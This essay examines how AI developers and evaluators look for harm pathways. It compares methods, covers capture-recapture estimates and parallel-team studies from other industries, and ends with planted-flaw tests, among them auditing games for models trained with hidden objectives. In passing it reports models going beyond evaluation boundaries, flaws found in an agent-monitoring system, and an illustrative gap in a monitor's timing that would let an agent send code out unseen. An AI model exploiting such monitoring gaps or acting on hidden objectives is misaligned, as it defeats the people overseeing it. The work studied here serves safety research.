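Publishing a poor result could help competitors. If a company announces that its workshops find 40 per cent of the pathways on a reference list, it may look worse than a rival that finds only 20 per cent but has never measured its recall. An OpenAI spokesperson made a related complaint about the California lawsuit, telling CBS News in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the state appeared to be singling out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. This is only weak support for the argument, because he was defending the company against a lawsuit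 and did not say that openness had put it at a disadvantage.

The benefits of a comparison are easier to share than its costs. Suppose an 18-team comparison costs $540,000, as in the earlier illustration, and knowing the better method is worth $200,000 to each of 12 developers. The results would be worth $2.4 million to the industry, more than four times the cost. But a company that paid for the whole study itself would lose $340,000, so each would do best to wait for another to pay.

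However, a developer keeps some of the benefit, because it also learns of pathways in its own system. Mylius reports that the two engineers in Google's STPA pilot found defects in an existing service, and that finding these defects at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Avoiding four incidents could easily pay for the analysis.

How much a developer benefits from testing its method depends on who would bear the harm. If an agent leaks the company's code, the company bears most of the loss, so it has good reason to find out beforehand how that could happen. But if a model helps someone start an epidemic, nearly all the loss falls on other people. The incentive to test a method is therefore probably weakest for the most severe harms.

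### What developers disclose about their methods

Outsiders can't judge how well developers look for pathways, because developers publish too little about how they do it. Mylius found that their safety frameworks describe no systematic method. Stelling and colleagues, working for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores range from 0 per cent, where a framework doesn't mention a practice, to 100 per cent, where it meets the highest standard.

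The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. One of them, risk identification, covers how a company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones and models how a risk turns into harm.

| Company | Overall score | Risk identification |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
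| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% |

A company that adopted the industry's best practice on every criterion would score 47 per cent for risk identification. Every company scored 10 per cent or less on the search for unknown risks. A few mentioned in their frameworks that red-teaming might reveal new risks, but none committed to a process for finding them.

Scores for risk modelling were somewhat better. Meta had the highest, at 41 per cent, because it says it maps the causal pathways to each catastrophic outcome and gives example scenarios. xAI came second with 31 per cent. Its framework sets out five steps by which someone could use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. Stelling and colleagues call this the leading practice in the industry.

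Companies earn these scores by describing a method. xAI would get the same credit for its five steps whether they were the only route to a weapon or one of fifty, and a company could raise its score by promising to use STPA without checking what STPA misses. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether commitments are present, not how good the processes are, because judging quality would require internal documents and data. Conversely, a company that had privately tested three methods and adopted the best would get no credit unless it wrote this into its framework.

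The scores also have ordinary limitations. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, one of the companies it assessed. The assessment covers only frameworks, and Anthropic has since replaced the version that SaferAI scored. Still, there is little sign elsewhere of developers testing their methods. Anthropic says in an account of its voluntary commitments that it uses feedback from outside experts to ensure its risk identification processes "are robust". Such feedback can improve a list of risks, but it doesn't measure which risks the list still misses.

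### Do the rules require a method that works?

European and Californian rules give these frameworks legal weight. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets risk-management criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. Stelling and colleagues, whose account of both rules this paragraph follows, don't mention any requirement for evidence of how many pathways a developer's method finds.

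Fining companies for breaking their own promises could even discourage them from producing such evidence. A company can easily keep a promise to hold workshops, but if it also promises to measure their recall every year, it can be fined for failing to do so. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may increase a company's legal exposure, but argue that this is the accountability the frameworks are supposed to provide. They also note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

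Outside evaluation could fill the gap if evaluators had to examine the method. The EU code says they should have "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. They report that evaluators often get limited information and little time. The same question arises for New York's law on advanced AI and for Illinois's SB 315, which provides for audits from 2028. An auditor who checks only whether a company held the workshops it promised won't find out what those workshops missed.

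### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, which the consulting firm Accenture owns. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Faculty's work and already had a commercial partnership with Accenture, although a group of evaluators had argued against such ties in an open letter.

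Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is more independent. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, six METR staff have a desk, company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk evaluators. Anthropic can't veto what they publish and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

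OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The agreement with the research group Transluce comes closest to a test of a developer's method. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception. They could well find that OpenAI has no test for some important behaviour. But one team reviewing one set of tests can't show whether another way of looking for pathways would have found more.

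Many researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Limited access to employees would matter a great deal for an STPA, which relies on talking to them. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

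Developers have also tried to control what evaluators publish. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over embedded evaluators in early October (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

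The reason Reuters gives is that the companies feared leaks of trade secrets to rivals. The terms the evaluators eventually got don't fit very well with the idea that the companies wanted to hide weak methods. Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's assessors, says OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, as the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

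### Developers do publish bad news

Developers do publish bad results, so fear of them can't explain everything. Anthropic has published an auditing exercise in which one of four teams failed to find a flaw planted in a model. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that models had gone beyond their intended boundaries during cyber evaluations at two outside testing partners. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

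Some of this openness followed the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI was under heavy pressure to explain itself. But Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had joined a METR pilot several months earlier. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models so it could assess the risks from agents used inside the companies. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic also took part in two more METR reviews, in October and November, after the critical one in May.

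Companies might still welcome a comparison less than these exercises. When a red team finds a hole in a monitoring system, engineers can fix it and the company can announce the fix. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants assessors to allow time for such fixes before they publish. A company can respond in the same way to pathways that a second method finds. But if the overlap between the two methods' lists implies that another 15 pathways exist that neither method found, the company can't fix them because it doesn't know what they are. It would still have to explain to regulators, and perhaps a court, an estimate that its list is incomplete.

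### Perhaps it is nobody's job

A simpler explanation is that no one is responsible for testing these methods and no customer asks for it. A business that buys access to a model may want to know whether the model is secure, but it is unlikely to ask what share of the threats was found by the workshop that produced the security tests. The developer's employees who run the workshop are busy preparing for a release.

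The frameworks give this explanation some support. Stelling and colleagues found that the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0 per cent, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0 per cent for involving internal auditors. Risk executives and internal auditors are among the most obvious people to ask whether a method works. The companies may have such staff without mentioning them in their frameworks, but there is little sign that anyone is responsible for checking the method.

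Outside organisations have a similar problem. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC, in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), that evaluators need a viable business model and that it isn't clear who will pay for their work. Evaluators with few staff will probably spend their time testing the models themselves, since governments and the public are worried about those. The science is also immature. AI companies and evaluators told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that current evaluations are far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. Evaluators who can't yet test a model reliably may see little point in testing the methods used to choose what to test for.

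A developer may avoid testing its own method because it fears what the test might show, but that fear doesn't explain why almost nobody else has run the comparison, including people with much less to lose. A university has no model to release and no safety case to defend, and a government institute might be glad to find that developers' methods miss things. Older industries also neglected the question, as Suokas complained in the 1980s.

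Neglect therefore seems the more important cause, although legal risk and competition could well become more important once somebody proposes a test. A funder could test this fairly cheaply by offering to pay for a comparison on an invented company and share the results only with the developer taking part. If developers accepted, the main obstacle was probably that nobody had asked, but the incentive argument would look much stronger if they refused even on those terms, especially if their lawyers objected.

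## What happens when independent teams get the same brief?

Other fields have funded the kind of study that AI lacks. In a parallel-team design, several teams analyse the same brief independently, and the organisers compare the lists of problems they find. European researchers have done this with the risks of ammonia plants, Britain's Ministry of Defence with the hazards of military equipment, and usability specialists with the faults of websites. All used working professionals instead of students. None of these studies was designed mainly to rank methods, but their results show how much competent teams disagree and how easily a difference between teams can be mistaken for a difference between methods.

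### Two benchmarks on ammonia plants

European regulators had a practical reason to pay. A 1982 directive on major accident hazards called for safety reports on dangerous plants, and authorities then had to judge risk analyses that companies and consultants carried out in different ways. According to the Joint Research Centre's *1987 Programme Progress Report Industrial Hazards* (1988), published risk studies were hard to compare and debates about their uncertainties had little factual basis.

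The centre, part of the European Commission, therefore organised a benchmark. It expected 13 teams, but only 11 analysed the same ammonia store between 1988 and 1990. The Commission paid part of the cost. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes the site as a sea terminal with a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, a pipeline and pressurised storage inside the plant.

*ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) reports that the teams' final results differed very widely, but the organisers could not trace the reasons in enough detail. In a full risk analysis, analysts list the possible accidents, estimate how often each would happen and calculate how many people it would harm. If organisers look closely only at the final figures, they can't easily tell at which stage the teams' results began to differ.

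One participant, the consultancy Technica, planned to analyse the site twice with the same software, once quickly with the default settings and once with more manual work. This is an easy way to see how much extra effort changes a result, although the second analysis would benefit from the first.

The Commission also part-funded a second benchmark, ASSURANCE (1998–2001), which investigated where such differences come from. Seven teams analysed another ammonia store. They included a British regulator, a Finnish research institute, an Italian university and a private consultancy. The Joint Research Centre and a Danish laboratory, Risø, coordinated the work. This time the organisers split the analysis into phases and held a workshop after each, so they could compare the teams' lists of accidents before anyone calculated a risk.

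The teams received documents about the plant and visited it once, for two days. They then asked the staff further questions in a long session. When no answer was available, all the teams adopted the same assumption, and the coordinators used email to make sure they all had the same information. An AI company could copy most of this procedure, replacing the site visit with a demonstration of the agent.

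The plant's owners agreed to take part only if nobody could identify it, so the organisers invented its surroundings and weather and gave it more neighbours than it had. Another CORDIS entry does name the plant used in the earlier benchmark. The teams' working reports remain unpublished, partly because they refer to confidential documents.

Each team used its own preferred techniques, and most combined several. Some examined deviations from normal operation, as in HAZOP. Others worked backwards from an accident to its causes, or went through the plant area by area with a checklist based on past accidents or national standards.

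The two coordinating institutes read the teams' reports and drafted a comparison, which all the partners discussed at a workshop before the coordinators finalised it. The teams therefore had a say in the assessment of their own work, and the scoring was not blind. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the main finding in a single sentence. The scenarios the teams selected differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important hazardous events.

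This result is fairly encouraging for both structured and unstructured methods, but it probably owes more to how familiar ammonia is than to the methods themselves. Engineers have stored ammonia for decades, so it isn't surprising that seven experienced teams all thought of a burst tank or a broken pipe. AI agents have no comparable history. The coordinators also had no outside list of important events to check the teams' answers against.

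The teams agreed less on initiating events, the failures that start an accident. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the teams' sets of these events as very different, with only partial overlap. A harm pathway includes these early steps. In AI, the equivalent result would be seven teams that all list "the agent leaks confidential code" but give seven different accounts of how it happens. A developer needs those accounts to decide what to block.

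Some of the differences may be due to filtering. Before submitting their selections, the teams ranked their scenarios and dropped those with minor consequences or, in some cases, very low probability. A scenario absent from a team's selection could therefore be one that the team discussed and discarded, or one that nobody on the team thought of. Organisers of an AI comparison could avoid this ambiguity by collecting the full list of scenarios before any ranking.

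### One plant, different estimates

In the next phase of ASSURANCE, the teams estimated how often each accident on an agreed list would happen. For a hose coming loose while a lorry was unloading ammonia, one team's figure amounts to once in about 270 years and another's to once in nearly seven million years. Lauridsen and colleagues found that some of the pipeline estimates also differed by a factor of about 10,000 or more.

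Part of the explanation is that the teams were not always analysing the same thing. For a major leak from the pipeline that feeds the plant, one team considered 10 metres of pipe and another considered 1,000 metres, although they had read the same documents, visited the same site and heard the same answers. Two teams studying an AI agent could easily differ in the same way if one counted only the tools the agent uses now and the other included every tool it could request. Scorers who matched their entries on "misuse of tools" would miss this difference.

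The six teams that calculated probabilities agreed more on how to rank the accidents by likelihood than on the probabilities themselves. They agreed on which accidents were least likely and nearly agreed on which were most likely. The seventh team counted how many independent failures would have to coincide, and its ranking could not be compared with the others.

So ASSURANCE offers some support for relying on a team's ranking of dangers, at least among analysts who share an approach, but very little for relying on the team's numerical estimates. The result of a comparison that gives more credit for "important" pathways may therefore depend heavily on whose estimates of importance the scorers adopt.

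### Two contractors bidding for one contract

On significant projects, Britain's Ministry of Defence may pay two competing companies to turn its requirements into a detailed specification, then choose between them. If the equipment could endanger anyone, both companies must analyse its hazards under the same defence standard. Caseley and colleagues used one such competition, for equipment to be fitted to a land vehicle, which gave the Ministry a parallel-team study at very little extra cost.

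The ministry wanted two bids anyway, so its procurement budget covered both companies' hazard analyses, and its research programme had to pay only for comparing the lists. The companies recorded 344 and 350 hours for drawing up a preliminary list of hazards, setting safety criteria and writing up the results in an initial safety case. Together, that is about 87 eight-hour days of work that a research project starting from nothing would have had to pay for. The records don't show how much of the time went on finding hazards.

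Independent safety auditors, who normally have access to a contractor's design documents, matched the two lists. One did this midway through the competition, and another did it at the end without seeing the earlier results.

| | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|
| First contractor's hazards | 45 | 40 |
| Second contractor's hazards | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards in total | 56 | 46 |
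| Share of the total on both lists | 39% | 76% |
| Estimated total from capture-recapture | 68 | 47 |

The midway figures leave out the hazards of some optional enhancements that the ministry later dropped.

The two lists seem to have converged. Caseley and colleagues suggest that hazard identification improved as the project matured, and they may well be right, since the second contractor added eight hazards while the first cut five. But the auditor also changed, which makes it hard to be sure. If the second auditor accepted ten matches that the first would have rejected, almost all the convergence would disappear. By the first auditor's standard, the final lists would then share 25 of 56 hazards, or 45 per cent, and the estimated total would be 66.

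Keeping the auditors apart made each comparison independent, but it also mixed up the effect of the auditor with the effect of time. The ministry could have separated the two effects by asking both auditors to match both pairs of lists. Caseley and colleagues say the matching was neither difficult nor costly, so this would have made the result much clearer for little extra work.

The contractors also had the same requirements, but each analysed its own design. One design used more toxic materials than the other, so a hazard that appears on only one list may not exist in the competitor's equipment. The same problem would arise if two AI companies analysed their own agents and compared the results, which is a good reason to give every team a description of the same system.

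Even when both contractors listed a hazard, they often rated its severity differently. They gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 shared hazards. For two hazards, one contractor chose the lowest severity and the other chose the highest. Caseley and colleagues found that differences between the designs reasonably explained most of the large gaps in severity.

The study can't show which method is better, because both contractors used HAZOP together with checklists and their experience of similar projects. Using similar methods also makes their findings less independent than capture-recapture requires, so the estimate that each contractor had found at least 85 per cent of the hazards by the end is probably too high.

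The arrangement seems worth copying. At the end of the competition, the ministry told the winner about some hazards it might have missed, so the customer got safer equipment as well as a research result. A government department that buys an AI agent could require each bidder to submit a pathway analysis and have an auditor match them against each other. But bidders would write partly to win the contract, so one might submit a long list to look diligent and another a short list to make its product look safe.

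### Nine teams on an email service

Usability evaluation is much like threat discovery. Specialists examine a product and list everything that might confuse or obstruct its users, with no complete list to check their work against. In the late 1990s Rolf Molich, a Danish usability consultant, began a series of Comparative Usability Evaluations (CUE), in which professional teams examine the same product separately.

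In CUE-2, nine teams evaluated the email service Hotmail. Together they reported 310 problems, 75 per cent of which were each reported by only one team. A client who hired just one of the nine teams would therefore not have heard about most of the problems the others reported.

Differences in reporting may have exaggerated the disagreement. Molich, Jeffries and Dumas (2007) mention in *Making Usability Recommendations Useful and Usable* that many of the Hotmail reports contained unclear descriptions. A scorer who can't work out what an entry means is unlikely to match it with another team's, and so records it as unique.

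### Seventeen teams on a hotel website

CUE-4 is more relevant here because the teams used two different methods. In March 2003, 17 teams evaluated the website of the Hotel Pennsylvania in New York, particularly its booking system. Nine teams watched people try to use the site, and the other eight carried out expert reviews, in which specialists examine a site without test users. The teams signed up through a conference workshop, so they seem to have volunteered their time to see how they compared with their peers.

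The organisers counted 340 different issues. Only nine appeared in more than half of the reports, and 205, or 60 per cent, were each reported by only one team. The organisers saw no practical difference between what the two methods found.

They also published the teams' reports with the names removed, so outsiders could redo the matching. Mimi Pave Musgrove, a master's student, went through about 600 entries and decided which described the same problem. Her results appear in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing*, by Lauesen and Musgrove (2005).

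| | Organisers' matching | Musgrove's matching |
|---|---|---|
| Different problems | 340 | 145 |
| Reported by one team only | 205 (60%) | 54 (37%) |

The two counts come from the same reports. By the organisers' count, most problems were noticed by only one team, while by Musgrove's, nearly two-thirds have support from at least two. Musgrove matched complaints generously. When one team complained about black text on a dark green background on one screen, and another complained about similar text on a different screen, she counted a single problem, because a careful developer who heard about one would fix both. That rule is sensible for a developer, but someone counting every fault on the site could reasonably reject it.

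Musgrove also seems to have worked without a second scorer. In AI comparisons, a figure such as "60 per cent of pathways came from one team" means very little until somebody else has repeated the matching. Nobody outside ASSURANCE can do this for its reports, because they are unpublished.

Watching different people use the site explains only part of the variation between teams. In a later study, CUE-9, Molich gave 35 professionals the same five videos of people using a car rental website. The professionals still reported largely different problems, more than 200 in all, and often disagreed about how serious a problem was. Since they all had the same evidence, the differences must lie in what each person noticed and chose to report.

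Agreement on a problem doesn't guarantee a useful report either. Molich and colleagues looked at six problems that at least ten of the CUE-4 teams had reported. One was that people clicked on unclickable pictures of credit cards. One team suggested making the pictures clickable, and another suggested removing them, which would have hidden which cards the hotel accepted. Of the 84 comments on the six problems, only 14 made a recommendation that was both good and clear enough to act on. A scorer who counts matched entries would give all the teams equal credit.

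### Did the two methods find different things?

Musgrove's list makes it possible to test whether the methods differed. User testing found 39 problems that no expert review found, expert reviews found 34 that no user test found, and both methods found the remaining 72. The two methods appear to complement each other well, so a company might conclude that it needs both.

But two groups of teams will produce different lists even if their methods are equally good. Lauesen and Musgrove calculated what chance alone would do. Suppose five of the 17 teams report a problem, and the method makes no difference. The five are then a random draw from the 17. The chance that exactly four of them are among the nine user-testing teams is:

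(126 × 8) ÷ 6,188 = 16.3%

If five teams report a problem, a split of four user-testing teams and one expert-review team can easily occur by chance. There are 126 ways to choose four of the nine user-testing teams and eight ways to choose one expert-review team. Together these give 1,008 of the 6,188 ways to choose any five teams, or about 16%.

Lauesen and Musgrove did this for every problem. Their expected values add up to about 37 problems that only user testing would find by chance, and about 31 that only expert reviews would. The actual numbers, 39 and 34, are very close, so nearly all the apparent difference between the methods could come from splitting 17 varied teams into two groups.

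This is probably the most useful result in these studies for someone comparing threat-discovery methods. When STPA analysts find pathways that a workshop missed, CUE-4 suggests that a second workshop might have found new pathways too, so it makes sense to ask how many before crediting STPA.

Lauesen and Musgrove overstate the result, however, when they say that the data confirm "with high accuracy" that the two methods are equally good at detecting a given problem. With only eight or nine teams per method, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Their calculation also wrongly assumes that all 17 teams were equally productive.

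They did find one possible difference between expert reviews and user tests. Of the 31 problems that only one team rated as serious, 20 came from expert reviews and 11 from user tests. Lauesen and Musgrove put the probability of so few coming from user tests at 3.8 per cent, and suggest that experts tend to overrate the severity of what they find. But they ran this test after noticing that the numbers looked odd, and a test for a gap in either direction would give about 7 per cent. A single expert team that gave high severity ratings could also account for several of the 20.

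The design of CUE-4 limits what anyone can conclude from it. Most teams chose their own method, and the organisers assigned one only to the few with no preference. User-testing teams had two weeks and expert reviewers had one, because recruiting test users takes time. If the best specialists preferred expert review, their skill might have made up for a weaker method or a shorter deadline.

The organisers also asked each team to report no more than 50 problems. Six teams reported exactly 50 and one reported 49, while the other ten reported between 20 and 36. The most productive teams probably found more problems than they reported. A limit like this reduces the work of scoring, but it hides part of the difference between a team that found 50 problems and one that found 90.

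### How much does another team add?

Parallel teams are much more useful for measuring how quickly a pooled list of problems grows as teams are added. Musgrove's counts let us calculate how many of the 145 problems a client would have learned about, on average, by hiring some of the 17 teams at random.

| Teams hired | Problems found on average | Share of the 145 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 24% |
| 2 | 54 | 37% |
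| 5 | 88 | 61% |
| 10 | 119 | 82% |
| 17 | 145 | 100% |

The second team adds about 20 problems, while the seventeenth adds about three. With the organisers' stricter matching, the seventeenth would still add about 12. The final row is 100 per cent because the list contains only what the 17 teams reported.

An AI company could use a table like this whichever method turned out to be better. If a second workshop adds many serious pathways, one workshop is not enough. If it adds almost nothing, the company might do better to spend the money elsewhere, though it couldn't yet tell whether the first workshop had found nearly everything or both had missed the same pathways.

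The same data can show whether to add another team or another method. The organisers would compare the overlap between two teams that used the same method with the overlap between two teams that used different ones. If a workshop and an STPA overlap much less than two workshops do, and the additional entries are real threats, the second method adds threats that a second workshop would not. CUE-4 gives little sign of such an effect between user tests and expert reviews of usability. Workshops and STPA differ in more ways than those two methods do, so the result could be different for AI.

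This calculation requires at least two teams per method. The defence study had two teams in all, and ASSURANCE had seven teams with almost as many combinations of techniques, so neither could have supported it.

### Separating the method from the team

None of these studies used random assignment. In ASSURANCE, a team's technique was tied to its employer and its country's regulatory traditions, so a difference between the Dutch and the French analyses could reflect the methods, the analysts' training or what each country's authorities expect to read.

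Letting teams choose their method has some merit. Professionals usually work with methods they know, and an STPA by people who would rather hold a workshop may be a poor example of STPA. But if teams choose, the study only compares what STPA enthusiasts find with what workshop enthusiasts find. A company that wants to know whether its existing staff should switch methods needs a study that randomly assigns methods to teams willing to use either one.

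With only a few teams, random assignment could still put the strongest ones on the same side. Organisers could reduce this risk by ranking the teams on relevant experience, pairing the most similar ones and tossing a coin within each pair. In CUE-4, a team's combined experience ranged from five years to 40, and most teams had only one or two people.

### What every team missed

Adding more teams can't directly show what every team missed, but capture-recapture gives a rough estimate of how many problems that is. In Musgrove's list, user testing found 111 problems and expert reviews found 106, with 72 in common, which implies a total of about 163. All 17 teams may therefore have missed about 18 problems, and the true number is probably higher because obvious problems push the estimate down.

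The opposite uncertainty affects entries that only one team reports. Each could be a valuable discovery or a false alarm, and comparing the lists can't show which. In the organisers' count, 61 of the 205 unique issues were rated serious or critical. The organisers could not prove that the expert reviews contained false alarms or missed real problems. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to keep only the pathways on which several teams agree. A company hires more teams in the hope of finding pathways that only one specialist can see.

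AI teams may be more likely to miss the same pathways than the teams in these studies, which could watch people struggle with a website or consult decades of accident reports. If ten AI teams closely agreed, they might have found everything, or they might all have missed the same pathway. To tell which, the organisers would have to know of at least some real pathways before the teams began.

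## Can planted pathways show how much a method finds?

If organisers plant some pathways in the test material, they know what the teams ought to find. They don't tell the teams which pathways they planted or how many. Afterwards, a scorer counts how many of the planted pathways each team reports. A team that reports six out of eight has a recall of 75 per cent, and nobody has to estimate a total.

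Organisers can plant a pathway in a written brief by including facts that create one when combined. For the research agent in the first example, they could mention early in the brief that staff read the monitoring program's reports only on weekday mornings, and thirty pages later that the agent runs experiments over the weekend. Neither fact is alarming alone, but together they mean the agent has two days to send code out of the company before anyone reads a warning.

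The choice of plants can easily decide the result. This one would probably favour STPA over a workshop, because it depends on a warning that arrives too late and STPA makes analysts ask about timing at every step. A plant about an employee with a grudge might favour a workshop, if someone in the room had dealt with such a person. The fairest arrangement is for several people to write the plants without knowing which methods the study will compare.

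### Seventy known flaws in two applications

Software security already has material for this design, because developers publish applications with deliberate flaws for people to practise on. Adamov and colleagues used two: AzureGoat, a cloud system with seven known flaws, and VulnBank, an imitation bank with 63, some in its AI customer-support service. They gave two threat-modelling tools diagrams and written descriptions of each application, but not the lists of flaws.

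One tool was ThreMoLIA, which Adamov and colleagues developed themselves. It combines a language model (GPT-5 in this test) with catalogues of known threats. The other was Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies STRIDE to a diagram using a fixed library of threats.

| Application | Tool | Known flaws covered |
|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| AzureGoat | Microsoft | 4 of 7 (57%) |
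| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, diagrams and descriptions only | 46 of 63 (73%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, some project documentation added | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, more documentation added | 52 of 63 (83%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, the two previous rows merged | 58 of 63 (92%) |
| VulnBank | Microsoft | 35 of 63 (56%) |

ThreMoLIA covered more flaws than the Microsoft tool in both applications, but the gap between 58 and 35 overstates its lead. The 58 combines results from two configurations, both of which had project documentation that the Microsoft tool did not have. When the tools had the same material, ThreMoLIA scored 46 and the Microsoft tool scored 35.

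Much of that smaller lead may come from one part of the bank, its AI customer-support service. The Microsoft tool missed all ten flaws there, while ThreMoLIA's best configurations covered them all. If the version without extra documentation did too, the tools were almost level on the other 53 flaws, at 36 and 35.

Other parts of the test could also have helped ThreMoLIA. Adamov and colleagues ran it three times in each configuration and used the aggregated results, but ran the Microsoft tool once. They don't say whether the scorer knew which tool had produced each list. GPT-5 may have seen the applications in its training data, since both are public. The researchers renamed them to reduce this risk, but a model might still recognise one from its structure.

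They also did not count false positives, so a tool could improve its score by attaching every common flaw to every component. AzureGoat's seven flaws include database injection and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets malicious code into a web page. A security engineer would suspect both in almost any web application with a database, without studying the diagram. A tool that lists them may therefore have a good catalogue of common flaws without being able to work out what is wrong with a particular system.

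Knowing the total does let researchers check other ways of estimating it. ThreMoLIA's two runs with documentation covered 54 and 52 flaws, with 48 in common and 58 overall. From that overlap, capture-recapture would estimate a total of 54 × 52 ÷ 48, or 58.5, which implies that the two runs had found nearly all the flaws. They had in fact missed five. An underestimate like this is expected when both runs use the same tool.

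### How many pathways should organisers plant?

A perfect score on seven flaws is weaker evidence than it looks. If a tool has the same chance of covering each flaw, and covering one flaw makes no difference to the others, its chance of covering all seven is that chance multiplied by itself seven times. For a tool with a true recall of 59 per cent:

0.59⁷ ≈ 0.025

The exact 95 per cent interval is a standard way to calculate which true rates are reasonably compatible with a result. For a score of 7 out of 7, it covers a true recall of about 59 to 100 per cent. A tool with a true recall of 59 per cent would get a perfect score about once in 40 attempts. For the Microsoft tool's 4 out of 7, the interval is about 18 to 90 per cent.

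Both tools were tested on the same seven flaws, so it is better to compare them only on the flaws that one tool covered and the other missed. There were three of these, and ThreMoLIA covered them all. If the tools were equally good, one or the other would still cover all three about one time in four.

Planting more pathways narrows the range, though fairly slowly.

| Planted pathways | True recall if a team finds all of them | True recall if a team finds half of them |
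|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69–100% | 19–81% |
| 20 | 83–100% | 27–73% |
| 40 | 91–100% | 34–66% |

These ranges are too narrow if the planted pathways resemble one another. The Microsoft tool covered none of VulnBank's ten flaws in customer support but 35 of the 53 others, presumably because its library contained little about AI, so the ten misses likely reflect a single gap. Organisers would learn more from ten different kinds of pathway than from ten versions of the same one.

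The ranges also apply to a single list, and teams using the same method can produce very different lists. The earlier estimate of nine teams per method to detect a 20-point difference was based on a standard deviation of 15 points in team recall. If those 15 points reflect only differences in ability, chance adds more variation when there are few plants. With ten plants and a true recall of 50 per cent, chance alone has a standard deviation of about 16 points. The combined standard deviation is then about 22 points, and the organisers would need 19 teams per method. With 40 plants they would need 12.

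Writing another 30 plants is much cheaper than recruiting another 14 teams. But 40 hidden weaknesses in one brief would make the company look unusually careless. Teams might notice and start looking for what the organisers planted instead of analysing the system.

### Flaws hidden inside AI models

In AI safety, researchers have mostly used planted flaws to test alignment audits, in which investigators examine a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group trained a model with a hidden objective, and four other teams who knew nothing about the training tried to identify the objective.

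The objective concerned the reward model, a second AI that scores a model's answers during training. The organisers had invented 52 mistakes that a reward model might make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, and the trained model tried to exploit them. After a period of open investigation, the organisers showed the teams one example of this behaviour and asked them for its cause and a list of other bad behaviour with the same cause.

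Three teams gave the right explanation and identified the 52 mistakes. On the fastest team, one researcher found the crucial training documents in 90 minutes. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

Access to the data was probably decisive, since the three teams that had it all succeeded by finding the few documents that described the mistakes. But only one team lacked access, and it may simply have been a weaker team. Anthropic itself advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared. Three successes in four are compatible with a true success rate from 19 to 99 per cent. The game also had only one planted objective, and a real model's data may not include documents that explain what is wrong with it.

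A follow-up test was at least as useful. The fastest team had found the documents with an interpretability tool, which looks for recognisable concepts in a model's internal activity. Anthropic then ran an ordinary search of the training data with the same prompt, and it worked equally well. The tool isn't redundant, because it succeeded on another task where the search failed, but the game alone would have overstated its value.

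Human teams can't repeat a test once they know what was planted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with an AI investigator that starts afresh each time. It uses 56 models, built by planting each of 14 behaviours in four different ways. The behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

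The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then submitted up to ten guesses. A language model decided whether any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 set-ups, one with ordinary chat and 12 with an extra tool, and ran each set-up 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 investigations per set-up.

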